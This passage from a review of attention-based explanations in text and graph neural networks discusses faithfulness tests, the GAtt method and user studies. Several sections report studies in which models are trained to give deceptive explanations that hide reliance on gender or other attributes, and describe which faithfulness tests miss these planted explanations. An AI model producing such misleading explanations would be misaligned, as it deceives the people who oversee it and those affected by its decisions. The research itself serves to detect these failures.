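The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets it performed far worse with the adversary's weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts real information into attention weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because the highlighted words can be useful for the task even if the LSTM reached its answer in some other way.

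For Wiegreffe and Pinter, whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one wants. Someone who wants a plausible rationale can accept one of several, but should test it on people. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model got from input to output. A recruiter deciding whether to trust a match needs something close to a faithful account, but for most displays the only evidence is that the rationale is plausible.

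### Support or suppression

Both sides in 2019 asked how much an input mattered. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, asked in which direction. Their test takes the input x\* with the largest explanation score, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

ΔC = confidence with x\* − confidence without x\*.

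A positive score means that x\* supports the prediction, so ΔC should be positive. If the model becomes more confident without x\*, the explanation fails the test. Attention weights have no sign, so they always imply that x\* supports the prediction.

Raw attention failed for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. A user who took the most prominent word or image region as a reason for the prediction would have been wrong about the direction of its effect in roughly a third of cases. The weighted-length measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, which also discards the sign, did about as badly in the overall comparison.

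Multiplying each weight by its gradient cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. This success is partly built into the test, because weight times gradient is the standard estimate of how the output changes when a weight drops to zero. Setting the weight to zero was one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed an input, and they averaged the results over all three. The missing sign explains only some of raw attention's failures. Multiplying each weight by only the size of its gradient, which still gives only positive scores, reduced the failures to 15%, 7% and 25%, so raw attention must often have picked the wrong input as well.

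Failures became more frequent as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models. Common faithfulness measures missed the problem because they average over many inputs, which hides a mistake about the top-ranked input, the one people look at on a screen.

### What people made of the displays

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to use certain words while putting almost no attention on them, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. One of their models predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon from a short biography, and relied partly on gender.

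Three graduate students saw 50 predictions with highlighted words from each of several versions of the model. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the misleading attention, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model still used gender. They rated the misleading highlights almost as highly as the ordinary ones for capturing what drove the predictions, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4.

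Three people is a very small sample, but the result doesn't depend much on who they were, because the misleading display contained nothing that could have pointed them to gender. The ordinary display did lead them to a real bias. Attention can therefore help people notice a problem when the developer trained the model honestly, but a display that shows no problem isn't evidence that the model has none.

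The title of a larger study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), is a stronger claim than its experiment can support. Akula and Zhu recruited 180 people from a university psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing, and divided them into nine groups. All the groups saw bird photographs with a model's predictions, and eight also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. The participants then judged which images the model would get right.

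The five groups that saw what Akula and Zhu call attention-based explanations did not do significantly better than the group that saw none. People did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the image that would change the model's answer. Participants rated the five attention-based methods between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other three methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

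None of the displays showed attention weights. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heat map of important image regions, and they made theirs with LIME, gradients and similar post-hoc methods applied to VGG-16, an image network with no attention layer. They also give no figures for the main comparison, and with about 20 people per group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study is evidence that heat maps did not help lay users anticipate an image model's mistakes, but it did not test whether attention weights would.

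Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, showed real attention weights to five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, with the words marked according to weights from the model's last layer, averaged over heads. The experts' mean ratings for the helpfulness of the highlights reached at most about 3 out of 5, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4. Among the display formats, they rated bars under the words lowest, at 1.57 to 1.75 depending on the type of article, although people can compare bar lengths more precisely than shades of colour. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether the highlights improved or worsened the experts' decisions.

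### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side of the debate over attention as explanation had definitive theoretical support, and Dangal and Shakya (2026) still describe the question as contested in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. Some researchers have turned to the more practical question of how to combine many attention weights into a score that predicts the effect of removing an input.

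Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this for language models by learning how far to rely on each head. They remove random parts of many example texts, record how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fit one coefficient θ per head to predict those changes. The score for a new piece of text is then

score = Σ θₗₕ × attentionₗₕ, summed over every layer l and head h.

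The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run new removals for every text, and took several times less computation. Plain averages over heads and layers were quite inaccurate for some models. This suggests that attention contains much of the needed information but averaging loses it, so displays that average may be inaccurate too. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to image regions, using 1,152 attention values per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Its training examples come only from correct answers, so its scores may be less reliable for wrong answers, which users most need to catch.

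Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights inside working language models to increase attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which according to one hypothesis help a model retain context. They confirmed that these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention, but only over short distances. Two small models performed no better, a third showed early signs of harm, and gains and losses in a fourth roughly cancelled out. Some of the null results concern longer distances, where the extra attention was not confirmed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because the models had not learned to work with the altered weights.

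### What carries over to graphs

The equal-weights test can be applied directly to graph neural networks. Veličković and colleagues had already run it on their protein model, where equal weights lowered F1 by much more than they did on the two news datasets. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the protein model's attention is therefore at least worth examining as an explanation.

Graph models also have the problem of mixed information, because message passing combines the features of neighbouring nodes. In the first layer of a GAT, the weights apply to each node's own features, as in Jain and Wallace's simple encoder. In the second layer, they apply to features that already contain information from neighbours, as in the LSTM. A high second-layer weight on the skill "stock control" may therefore reflect the skill itself or the candidate whose information passed through it. This suggests that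 attention should be easier to interpret in shallow graph models than in deep ones, though none of these text experiments tests that.

Repetition probably matters as well. If a candidate and a vacancy share four relevant skills, removing the one with the thickest line may not change the prediction. A developer who can train a text model to hide its use of gender could presumably do the same with a graph model.

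The shuffling test needs more care in a GAT. Jain and Wallace's models use one set of weights for the whole text, but a GAT has a separate set for each node, normalised over its neighbours, so a tester has to shuffle within each neighbourhood to keep the sums at 1. A node with two incoming weights has only one other order to try, whereas a review of 179 words has far too many to try them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about too much freedom is therefore weaker for a single node, but it applies again if the tester alters thousands of nodes at once.

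Removal is also more complicated in graphs, because one edge can act in several layers. In the infection example from Shin and colleagues, the edge from node 40 to node 27 contributed 0.475 over two layers. Suppose a tester sets only the second-layer weight to zero and rescales the rest, as Serrano and Smith did. Node 27's weight on itself rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the edge still contributes 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 through the first layer. The prediction might barely change, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the edge was unimportant. Tests on graphs usually delete the edge from every layer instead.

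Graph researchers now tend to acknowledge the dispute and use attention anyway. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, review both sides, call the matter debated, and conclude that they must treat attention "with care". They then build a new graph layer that computes attention between concepts, which are groups of similar nodes that the model discovers, instead of between raw features. The layer has a single head, which avoids the problem of averaging across heads. They choose static attention because they consider one global ranking easier to interpret. This choice suits someone studying the whole model better than a recruiter asking about one vacancy.

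The layer doesn't rely on attention alone, because in early experiments attention between concepts failed to capture the structure of the graph. The weight it applies to an edge is

w = (1 − γ)s + γα,

where α is the attention weight, s is a fixed weight based on how many neighbours the two nodes have, and γ is a learned number that training pulls towards 0.8. With γ at 0.8, an edge with α = 0.5 and s = 0.25 gets a weight of 0.45. A display of α alone would leave out the structural part. Magister and Liò evaluate the layer by its accuracy, by how well the concepts predict the label, and by looking at the concepts themselves, so the faithfulness of its attention weights remains untested.

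## Computer tests of attention weights in graph models

Researchers can test a graph model's attention weights without showing them to anyone. They either alter an edge and measure how much the prediction changes, or check whether the highest-scoring edges are the ones known to determine the label. Most claims about whether graph attention is faithful are based on one of these tests, and both can give misleading results.

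### Changing an edge

Many papers report two forms of fidelity. Positive fidelity is how much the prediction changes when testers remove the explanation, and it should be large. Negative fidelity is how much the prediction changes when they keep only the explanation, and it should be small. If a job match scores 0.90 with the whole graph, 0.40 without its three thickest edges and 0.85 with only those three, positive fidelity is 0.50 and negative fidelity is 0.05.

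A graph with missing edges may be unlike any graph in the model's training data. A model trained on whole molecules might give an odd prediction for half a molecule, regardless of which half is kept. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns about this shift and adds that fidelity can favour redundant explanations. *BAGEL* (2022) points out the extreme case, in which the full input counts as a faithful explanation. A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the explanation.

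None of the remedies is perfect. *Zorro* (2021) lists "remove and retrain" among the usual set-ups. Retraining adds the reduced graphs to the training data, but it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) replaces features with their training averages instead of deleting them. When it removes a neighbour, it rescales the remaining weights, which also changes the other neighbours' contributions. In one version of its model, the output is an exact sum of separate terms, so testers can subtract one term without changing the others.

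Shin and colleagues weaken an edge instead of removing it. They set its raw score to zero before the softmax, so the weights still sum to 1, as in normal use. For the warehouse vacancy, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the weight on stock control from 0.67 to 0.21 and the weighted sum from about 1.2 to 0.06. Deleting the edge would lower the sum to −0.46.

Setting a raw score to zero doesn't always weaken an edge, though. The vacancy's link to itself already has a score of 0, so the procedure doesn't change it, even though its weight is 0.09. For the lorry driver vacancy, whose scores were −0.4 and −0.6, setting the score for stock control to zero would raise its weight from 0.55 to 0.65. Among edges into the same node, those with high weights also have high raw scores, so the procedure reduces their scores most, which somewhat favours attention-based scores.

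### Comparing scores with a known answer

In a ground-truth comparison, the tester doesn't change the graph, so the model isn't given strange inputs. The usual score is again AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But the comparison assumes that the model reached its answer the way the dataset's makers intended. *Zorro* says it is impossible to collect the true explanation of a prediction, because that would be like asking a trained model what it was thinking.

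Even the well-known house dataset has this problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the full house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle inside it. If a model needs only the triangle, a faithful explanation highlights the triangle and scores lower for omitting the house's other edges. The paper proposes searching for the smallest pattern that leads the particular model to the correct prediction and using that as the ground truth.

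Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raise this objection in their 2021 paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which is also the source of Shin and colleagues' infection dataset. A few nodes in a random graph are infected, and every other node is labelled with its distance from the nearest infected one. The ground truth is the shortest path between them. If a node has two equally short paths, a model could use either, and scoring against a fixed answer key would count half the evidence as missing. Following Faber and colleagues' advice, Shin and colleagues score only nodes with a single shortest path, which leaves 974 of 5,000 nodes for their three-layer models. On the house dataset, they found that their own method favoured the edges nearest the target node even within the house, a pitfall that Faber and colleagues had described.

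*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explanation methods on three datasets with known answers and found a strong positive correlation between the methods' removal scores and their ground-truth scores. This gives some support for using removal tests on datasets without known answers, though three datasets built around small patterns are limited evidence.

Reference points make the results of either test easier to interpret. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which includes GAT among its models, compares explanation methods with random scores, the ground truth, and an inverted ground truth in which an edge scored 1 gets 0. If a removal test gives similar results for the true and inverted explanations, either the test is poor or the model never used the edges that the ground truth marks as important, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

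### GAtt: following an edge to the prediction

Shin and colleagues argue that researchers have underrated graph attention because they average the weights over layers. Their alternative, GAtt, uses a computation tree rooted at the node whose prediction needs explaining. The root's children are the nodes whose messages it receives at the last layer, including itself, and each child's children are the nodes whose messages it received one layer earlier. The same edge can appear in several places in the tree.

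For each appearance, GAtt multiplies the edge's weight by all the weights between it and the root. It then adds up the results. For an edge from node i to node j and a prediction about node v, the score is

φ = Σₘ C⁽ᵐ⁾ᵥⱼ × A⁽ᵐ⁾ⱼᵢ, summed over the layers m.

A⁽ᵐ⁾ⱼᵢ is the weight that node j gives node i in layer m. C⁽ᵐ⁾ᵥⱼ is the share of j's layer-m output that reaches node v through the later layers, summed over all routes. In the last layer, C is 1 if j is v and 0 otherwise.

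GAtt therefore gives the edge from node 40 to node 27 a score of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, where plain averaging gives 0.575. Averaging can also reverse the ranking of two edges. Node 70 is two steps from node 27 and reaches it only through node 40. Suppose the edge from 70 to 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Averaging would give it 0.9, more than the nearer edge's 0.575, while GAtt would give it 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, less than half the nearer edge's 0.475. Averaging ranks the farther edge higher because it counts that edge's second-layer weight, which only affects node 40's final numbers and plays no part in the prediction for node 27.

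GAtt is also fast, because it only multiplies weights that the model has already computed. Scoring the edges for 10,000 predictions on a large citation network took 924 seconds, compared with more than eight hours for GNNExplainer. But like raw weights, its scores don't account for the messages and can't be negative.

### GAtt's results on GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues trained models with one attention head on four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. For 100 random nodes in each network, they weakened every edge that could affect the prediction, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the model's confidence in its original label. The table shows the Pearson correlation between this drop and the edge's score in two-layer models. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and random scores had correlations near 0.

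| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaging | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For the original GAT, the improvement over averaging is large on every dataset. Displaying averaged weights from such a model therefore gives users a much worse guide to the prediction than the same weights could provide.

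On Cora, GAtt scores account for about 72% of the variation in the confidence drop for GAT (a correlation of 0.85, squared), but only about 1% for GATv2. Correlations on Cora were also low for SuperGAT, a third attention model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.17.

Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to static attention, which they think makes GAT's weights more predictable. If they are right, that is awkward for display designers. Of the two models, only GATv2 can use a thick line to mean that a particular skill matters to a particular vacancy, but users can learn much less from its lines than from GAT's about what would happen if an edge were weaker.

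They also emphasise a different measure, based on whether weakening an edge changes the predicted label. GAtt did well on this measure for both models, with an AUC on Cora of 0.98 for GAT and 0.96 for GATv2, against 0.73 and 0.62 for averaging. On the web-page networks, its scores for two-layer GATv2 models were lower, between 0.73 and 0.85.

GAtt can have both a high AUC and a low correlation. If only a few edges ever flip a prediction and GAtt ranks those few near the top, the AUC will be high even if the order of the other edges is close to arbitrary. The rank correlations suggest this is happening. For GATv2 on Pubmed they were slightly negative. Even for GAT on Arxiv, where the Pearson correlation was 0.78, the two rank correlations were only 0.20 and 0.26, so a small number of high-scoring edges probably produced most of the 0.78. GAtt may therefore be good enough for displaying the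 top three edges, but it is not good enough for a drawing in which the thickness of every line is supposed to be meaningful.

On the artificial datasets, three-layer models gave these AUC scores against the ground truth.

| Method | GAT, houses | GAT, infection | GATv2, houses | GATv2, infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Plain averaging | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
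| Gradients | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GAtt is the only method here that scores above 0.85 in every column. FastDnX, which explains a model using a simpler copy of it, scores highest on the houses but close to chance on infection with GATv2, so a single dataset is a poor basis for choosing a method. On infection, GATv2 predicted the labels more accurately than GAT (99.9% against 92.7%), but its attention matched the infection paths less well.

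Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph models are "indeed highly explainable" when GAtt processes their weights. Most of their evidence on the original GAT supports this, subject to the reservation about the raw scores, but their evidence on GATv2 supports only the narrower claim that GAtt usually identifies the edges that can flip a prediction.

### How much of the result comes from attention?

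GAtt's scores depend on both the attention weights and the graph's structure. Even if all of a node's neighbours had equal attention weights, edges close to the target would score higher, and so would edges into nodes with few neighbours. Shin and colleagues compare GAtt with random scores and with averaging, but not with GAtt applied to equal weights, which would have separated the effect of the attention weights from that of the graph's structure.

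One simplified version of GAtt adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge appears in the computation tree, without multiplying by the later weights. On Cora with two layers, it reached a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for full GAtt and 0.18 for averaging. This suggests that most of the gain over averaging came from counting each place the edge appears. With three layers, where each route is longer, the simplified version's correlation fell to 0.64, while full GAtt's was 0.86.

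An older study gives another reason to suspect that attention contributes little on these datasets. Li, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, trained GATs on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the protein network that Veličković and colleagues used. On all three citation networks, the weights were almost the same as plain averaging would give. In the first layer on Cora, the largest difference between any two of a node's weights averaged 0.006 over 100 training runs. The largest weight averaged 0.279, so a node's thickest line would be only about 2% thicker than its thinnest. Users wouldn't notice that, but if the display rescales the lines to make the difference visible, they will see a clear difference between weights that were almost equal.

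On the protein data, the weights grew more concentrated from layer to layer, and different heads attended to different neighbours. This fits the earlier finding that equal weights lowered the protein model's accuracy. Li and colleagues found the contrast between datasets so regular that a simple classifier could identify a graph's dataset from its attention statistics alone, with 97% accuracy.

So the datasets on which GAtt scored best may be ones where a GAT hardly uses its attention. This isn't certain, because the models in the two studies differ in size and number of heads. But Shin and colleagues also report that swapping one head for another in a four-head model barely changed GAtt's correlation, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 on Cora. They infer that the heads probably had similar weights, as they would if attention were nearly uniform.

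Concentrated attention that varies between heads, as on the protein network, would be a harder test for GAtt because the heads have to be combined first, which Shin and colleagues do by averaging. With eight heads instead of one, GAtt's correlation for three-layer models fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. The original GAT for Cora had eight heads in its first layer, so the single-head figures are probably too high for models in ordinary use.

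### Training the weights to be stable

A developer can also change the model so that its weights make better explanations. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, were concerned that small changes to a graph can rearrange the attention weights. Their method, FGAI, replaces the original attention with a version that has to meet four conditions:

1. Its top-ranked neighbours should overlap with those of the original attention.
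2. Its top-ranked neighbours should stay the same when noise disturbs the weights.
3. Its predictions should be close to the original model's.
4. Its predictions should also withstand the noise.

The ranking conditions are not enough without the others. Hu and colleagues note that weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same order as weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049 but would mix the messages very differently.

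To test FGAI, researchers attached extra nodes and edges to a few nodes in each graph. On a network of photography products from Amazon, this cut the F1 score of an ordinary GAT from 0.82 to 0.24, while FGAI's stayed at about 0.86. The attention weights also changed much less with FGAI than with the ordinary GAT.

They then deleted edges in order of attention, from 10% to 50% of the graph, and counted how many predictions stayed correct. Deleting high-weight edges should do more damage than deleting low-weight ones, and on undisturbed graphs it did for every model. On the disturbed graphs, the predictions of an ordinary GAT or GATv2 improved when low-weight edges were deleted, even though the display would have drawn those edges as thin lines. FGAI showed the expected pattern on the disturbed graphs too.

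Stable weights can still be unfaithful. If a new edge changes what the model relies on, a faithful explanation should change too, and weights that never changed would be stable but useless. On the Amazon photo data, layer normalisation, one of the alternatives in the comparison, kept a GAT's weights nearly as stable as FGAI did, but with an F1 score of only 0.44. FGAI's first condition also assumes that the original ranking was worth keeping. The deletion test is better evidence of faithfulness, but it tests groups of edges across a whole graph, so it doesn't confirm the ranking around any single node.

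### Training the weights to be concentrated

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* addresses the opposite problem, attention weights that are too evenly spread to single anything out. Teams of three to five simulated robots had to reach their own goals without colliding, pass through a gap in a wall, or find a landmark together. Each robot received messages from all the others through a single GATv2 layer, so the weights did not have to be combined across layers.

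The researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λH, where H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ.

H is the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when they are equal. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. λ sets how strongly training favours concentrated weights.

Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the best fidelity, measured as positive minus negative fidelity, and attention came second. With the penalty, attention overtook GNNExplainer and also became the most faithful of the three methods on a measure that compares the model's output for the whole graph with its output for the explanation alone. GNNExplainer's results were mixed, so the penalty did not improve every explanation.

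This is the clearest case of raw attention weights becoming good explanations, but the improvement came from changing the model. A robot that takes 97% of its input from one teammate is easy to explain by naming that teammate. A developer who has already trained a model with diffuse attention can't get the same benefit by displaying its weights differently.

The researchers report little or no loss of performance. Success rates mostly held steady or improved, though in the landmark task the average time rose from 112 to 145 steps for three robots and from 95 to 135 for four, with very large variation between runs. It is an open question whether a recommender could concentrate its attention with as little loss, since a job match that depends on twenty weak signals would have to depend on only a few.

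### Explanations that pass the tests

A test of faithfulness needs a baseline. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) studied models that produce an explanation as part of making the prediction. They compared the explanations with random pieces of the same graph, matched in size. On one set of molecules, ProtGNN's explanations had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but the random pieces also scored 0.00. GISST, which uses an attention layer to pick out the important edges, did worse than random pieces on all three measures on another set of molecules, although its results varied a lot between runs.

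Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, went further and built explanations they knew to be false. The models they studied have an extractor, which selects a small piece of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier, which makes the prediction from that piece. One of the models, GSAT, selects the piece with a form of attention. This design seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because the classifier receives only the selected piece.

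In an example from Azzolin and colleagues, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that have no links. The model has to predict whether there are more blue nodes than red. The extractor can count them, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if there aren't. The classifier only has to recognise the colour. Every prediction is correct, but the user sees a green or violet node that has nothing to do with the question. They proved that several popular models can reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

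They then deliberately trained three kinds of model to give such explanations, using the coloured graphs, molecules, sentences and images of digits. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations closely matched the planted ones, and accuracy either rose or fell by no more than about two percentage points. A company that wanted to hide its use of a protected attribute could do the same.

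Standard tests often missed the deception. On the coloured graphs, a test that deletes random edges outside the explanation rejected between 0% and 11% of the planted explanations, because the models counted nodes and did not use edges. On the molecules, positive fidelity rejected only 4% to 5%. Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test, EST. It keeps the explanation, restores different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any version changes the prediction. EST rejected 94% to 97% of the planted explanations on the molecules, but only about half on the coloured graphs.

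EST can reject a faithful explanation because one of the partial graphs was unlike those the model was trained on. Azzolin and colleagues accept this in exchange for catching more unfaithful explanations. EST also can't detect when an explanation is padded with irrelevant parts of the graph. On the sentences, GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

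False explanations also appeared without any attack. When GSAT was trained normally on the coloured graphs, EST rejected 59% of its explanations and negative fidelity rejected 12%. On the digit images, GSAT picked out the digit and EST rejected about 2% of its explanations. A developer can't tell in advance which result training will produce.

Azzolin and colleagues trained models to produce explanations that closely matched the ones people had marked as correct, while the models also relied on features that the explanations left out. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* relies mainly on agreement with human-annotated explanations because of the flaws in fidelity. That is a reasonable way to measure plausibility, but the models Azzolin and colleagues trained would pass this test even though their explanations are incomplete.

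An ordinary GAT has no separate extractor, so the proof doesn't cover it. But in its later layers, nodes already hold their neighbours' information, so a heavily weighted node could be doing little more than passing on that information.

### Would another method be steadier?

If attention is unreliable, a developer might turn to a post-hoc explainer such as GNNExplainer. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested how consistent GNNExplainer is in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained three kinds of model, one of them a GAT with GATv2 attention, to distinguish graphs whose links form at random from graphs in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, so that a few nodes collect a great many links. Each node had four features: its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, and two measures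 of how tightly connected its surroundings are.

Every model classified the graphs perfectly, but the importance GNNExplainer gave each feature varied with the type of model, number of layers, size of the internal representation and random starting point. The number of links, the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph, was often not the most important feature.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov take this as a warning against trusting GNNExplainer, but the results have another possible reading. A few very well-connected nodes also raise the average number of links among their neighbours, so a model could classify the graphs by that feature instead. Models with different starting points may also have learned different rules, and a faithful explainer should then give different answers. The mismatch with theory comes from a ground-truth comparison, which has the usual weakness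 that the model may not have used the expected clue. Running GNNExplainer several times on one fixed model would help to distinguish instability in the explainer from differences between models.

The study also scored node features, which attention weights don't cover, so it can't show whether attention is steadier than GNNExplainer on edges. Either way, this is a problem for someone who has to check a prediction, because two developers could train equally accurate models on the same data and give the user different reasons for the same answer.

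## How user studies score understanding and checking

Researchers have to test even a faithful display on people to find out whether it helps them. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 128 papers on explainable AI, or 0.70% of the total, had tested their explanations on people. Many of those tests consisted of little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable.

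Better studies use several measures, and a display can score well on one and badly on another. The table shows what each measure would involve for a recruiter looking at the warehouse vacancy.

| Measure | Example question | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | Do you trust this match, from 1 to 7? | The recruiter likes or believes the display |
| Comprehension question | Which link has the highest weight? | The recruiter can read the display |
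| Forward simulation | Will the model recommend this new candidate? | The recruiter can predict the model |
| Predicting a change | Would the match survive without stock control? | The recruiter can predict how the model responds to a change |
| Spotting wrong predictions | Which of these 20 matches are mistakes? | The recruiter can tell right predictions from wrong ones |
| Decision accuracy and time | Whom would you interview? | The recruiter and the model decide well together |

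Researchers need a computer test to find out whether the display matches the model, because none of these measures can show that. For this reason, in *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) decided not to ask people which explanation they preferred.

### Agreement scales and ceiling effects

Ratings of trust, transparency and satisfaction are quick to collect and matter to a company that wants people to use its product, but they don't measure any kind of checking. A user may trust a display because it looks tidy, or find it transparent after misreading it. Ratings are also hard to compare across studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier one.

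User studies sometimes name a rating after a harder test. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) reports a "simulatability" score from a study in which human participants saw a large graph and a small piece of it, and rated how well the piece reproduced the prediction for the whole, without having to predict anything themselves.

High ratings can also make it impossible to tell good explanations from bad ones, a problem called a ceiling effect. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) presents a method that lists the features a GNN relies on for each class and has a language model turn the list into a short rule. The rule for papers on reinforcement learning, for instance, includes the words "reward", "policy" and "agent". Graduate students and collaborators rated 34 of these rules from 1 to 5, and 93% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.79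 across five datasets.

Two standard measures of agreement between raters, which subtract the agreement expected by chance, were close to zero (0.08 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect). Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the ceiling effect and prefer a simpler measure, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other, which was 86.9%. Chance alone would produce about the same result. If two people each gave a 4 or 5 to 93% of the rules without reading them, both would do so for about 86% of the rules (0.93 × 0.93), and those pairs of ratings would always be within one point. The ratings therefore give almost no evidence that the raters could tell a better rule from a worse one.

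The raters also judged whether each rule correctly described the class. Anyone who knows that reinforcement learning involves rewards can do that without knowing what the GNN did. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that the study had no control with shuffled features, which would have shown whether raters also gave 4s and 5s to rules built from the wrong words.

### Comprehension questions and over-interpretation

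Comprehension questions have right answers, so they can reveal misreadings that a rating would miss. But they usually cover only what the explanation states, so they can miss unsupported conclusions that people draw from it.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people online, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of simple models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about information the explanation gives ("explicated") and the other was about information it leaves out ("unspecified"), so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

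One of the explanations was a bar chart of how heavily the model relied on glucose, body mass index and other features overall. The bars added up to 1 and had no sign, much like attention weights. About 68% of participants judged the explicated statement correctly, but fewer than 39% did so for the unspecified one. In one version, the unspecified statement claimed that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, which can't be determined from the chart because it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Participants who got this question wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

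The explanations that participants found easy to understand were the most misleading. Participants did best on questions about explicitly stated information with the bar chart and with a map of how two features change the prediction (85% correct), and they rated both as easier to understand than the alternatives. They were better at recognising the limits of a text explanation that described the smallest change needed for a different result, although only 53% correctly answered the question about what it explicitly stated.

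Some of the errors may come from the answer format. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times, and some may have avoided it because it felt like giving up. Xuan and colleagues also didn't test graphs or attention weights, but their method would carry over easily. A researcher could ask a recruiter which line is thickest, then whether the transport link counted for or against the match. With ordinary attention weights, the correct answer to the second question is "cannot infer".

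### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation is a stricter test because participants have to apply what they have learned to a new case. Researchers can easily set it up badly in two ways.

If participants see an explanation while predicting a model's output, the explanation itself can reveal that output. Suppose a display highlights the first word of a review whenever the model's output is positive and the second word whenever it is negative. Participants could soon predict every output from the highlighting without learning anything about how the model reads reviews. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by showing explanations only during a learning phase. In their human study, each participant saw 40 film reviews with the model's predictions and explanations, then guessed the model's output for 20 new reviews without explanations.

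Participants can also score well by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. The film-review model was right 93.5% of the time, so anyone who could recognise a positive review would have predicted about 93.5% of its outputs. Pruthi and colleagues therefore chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

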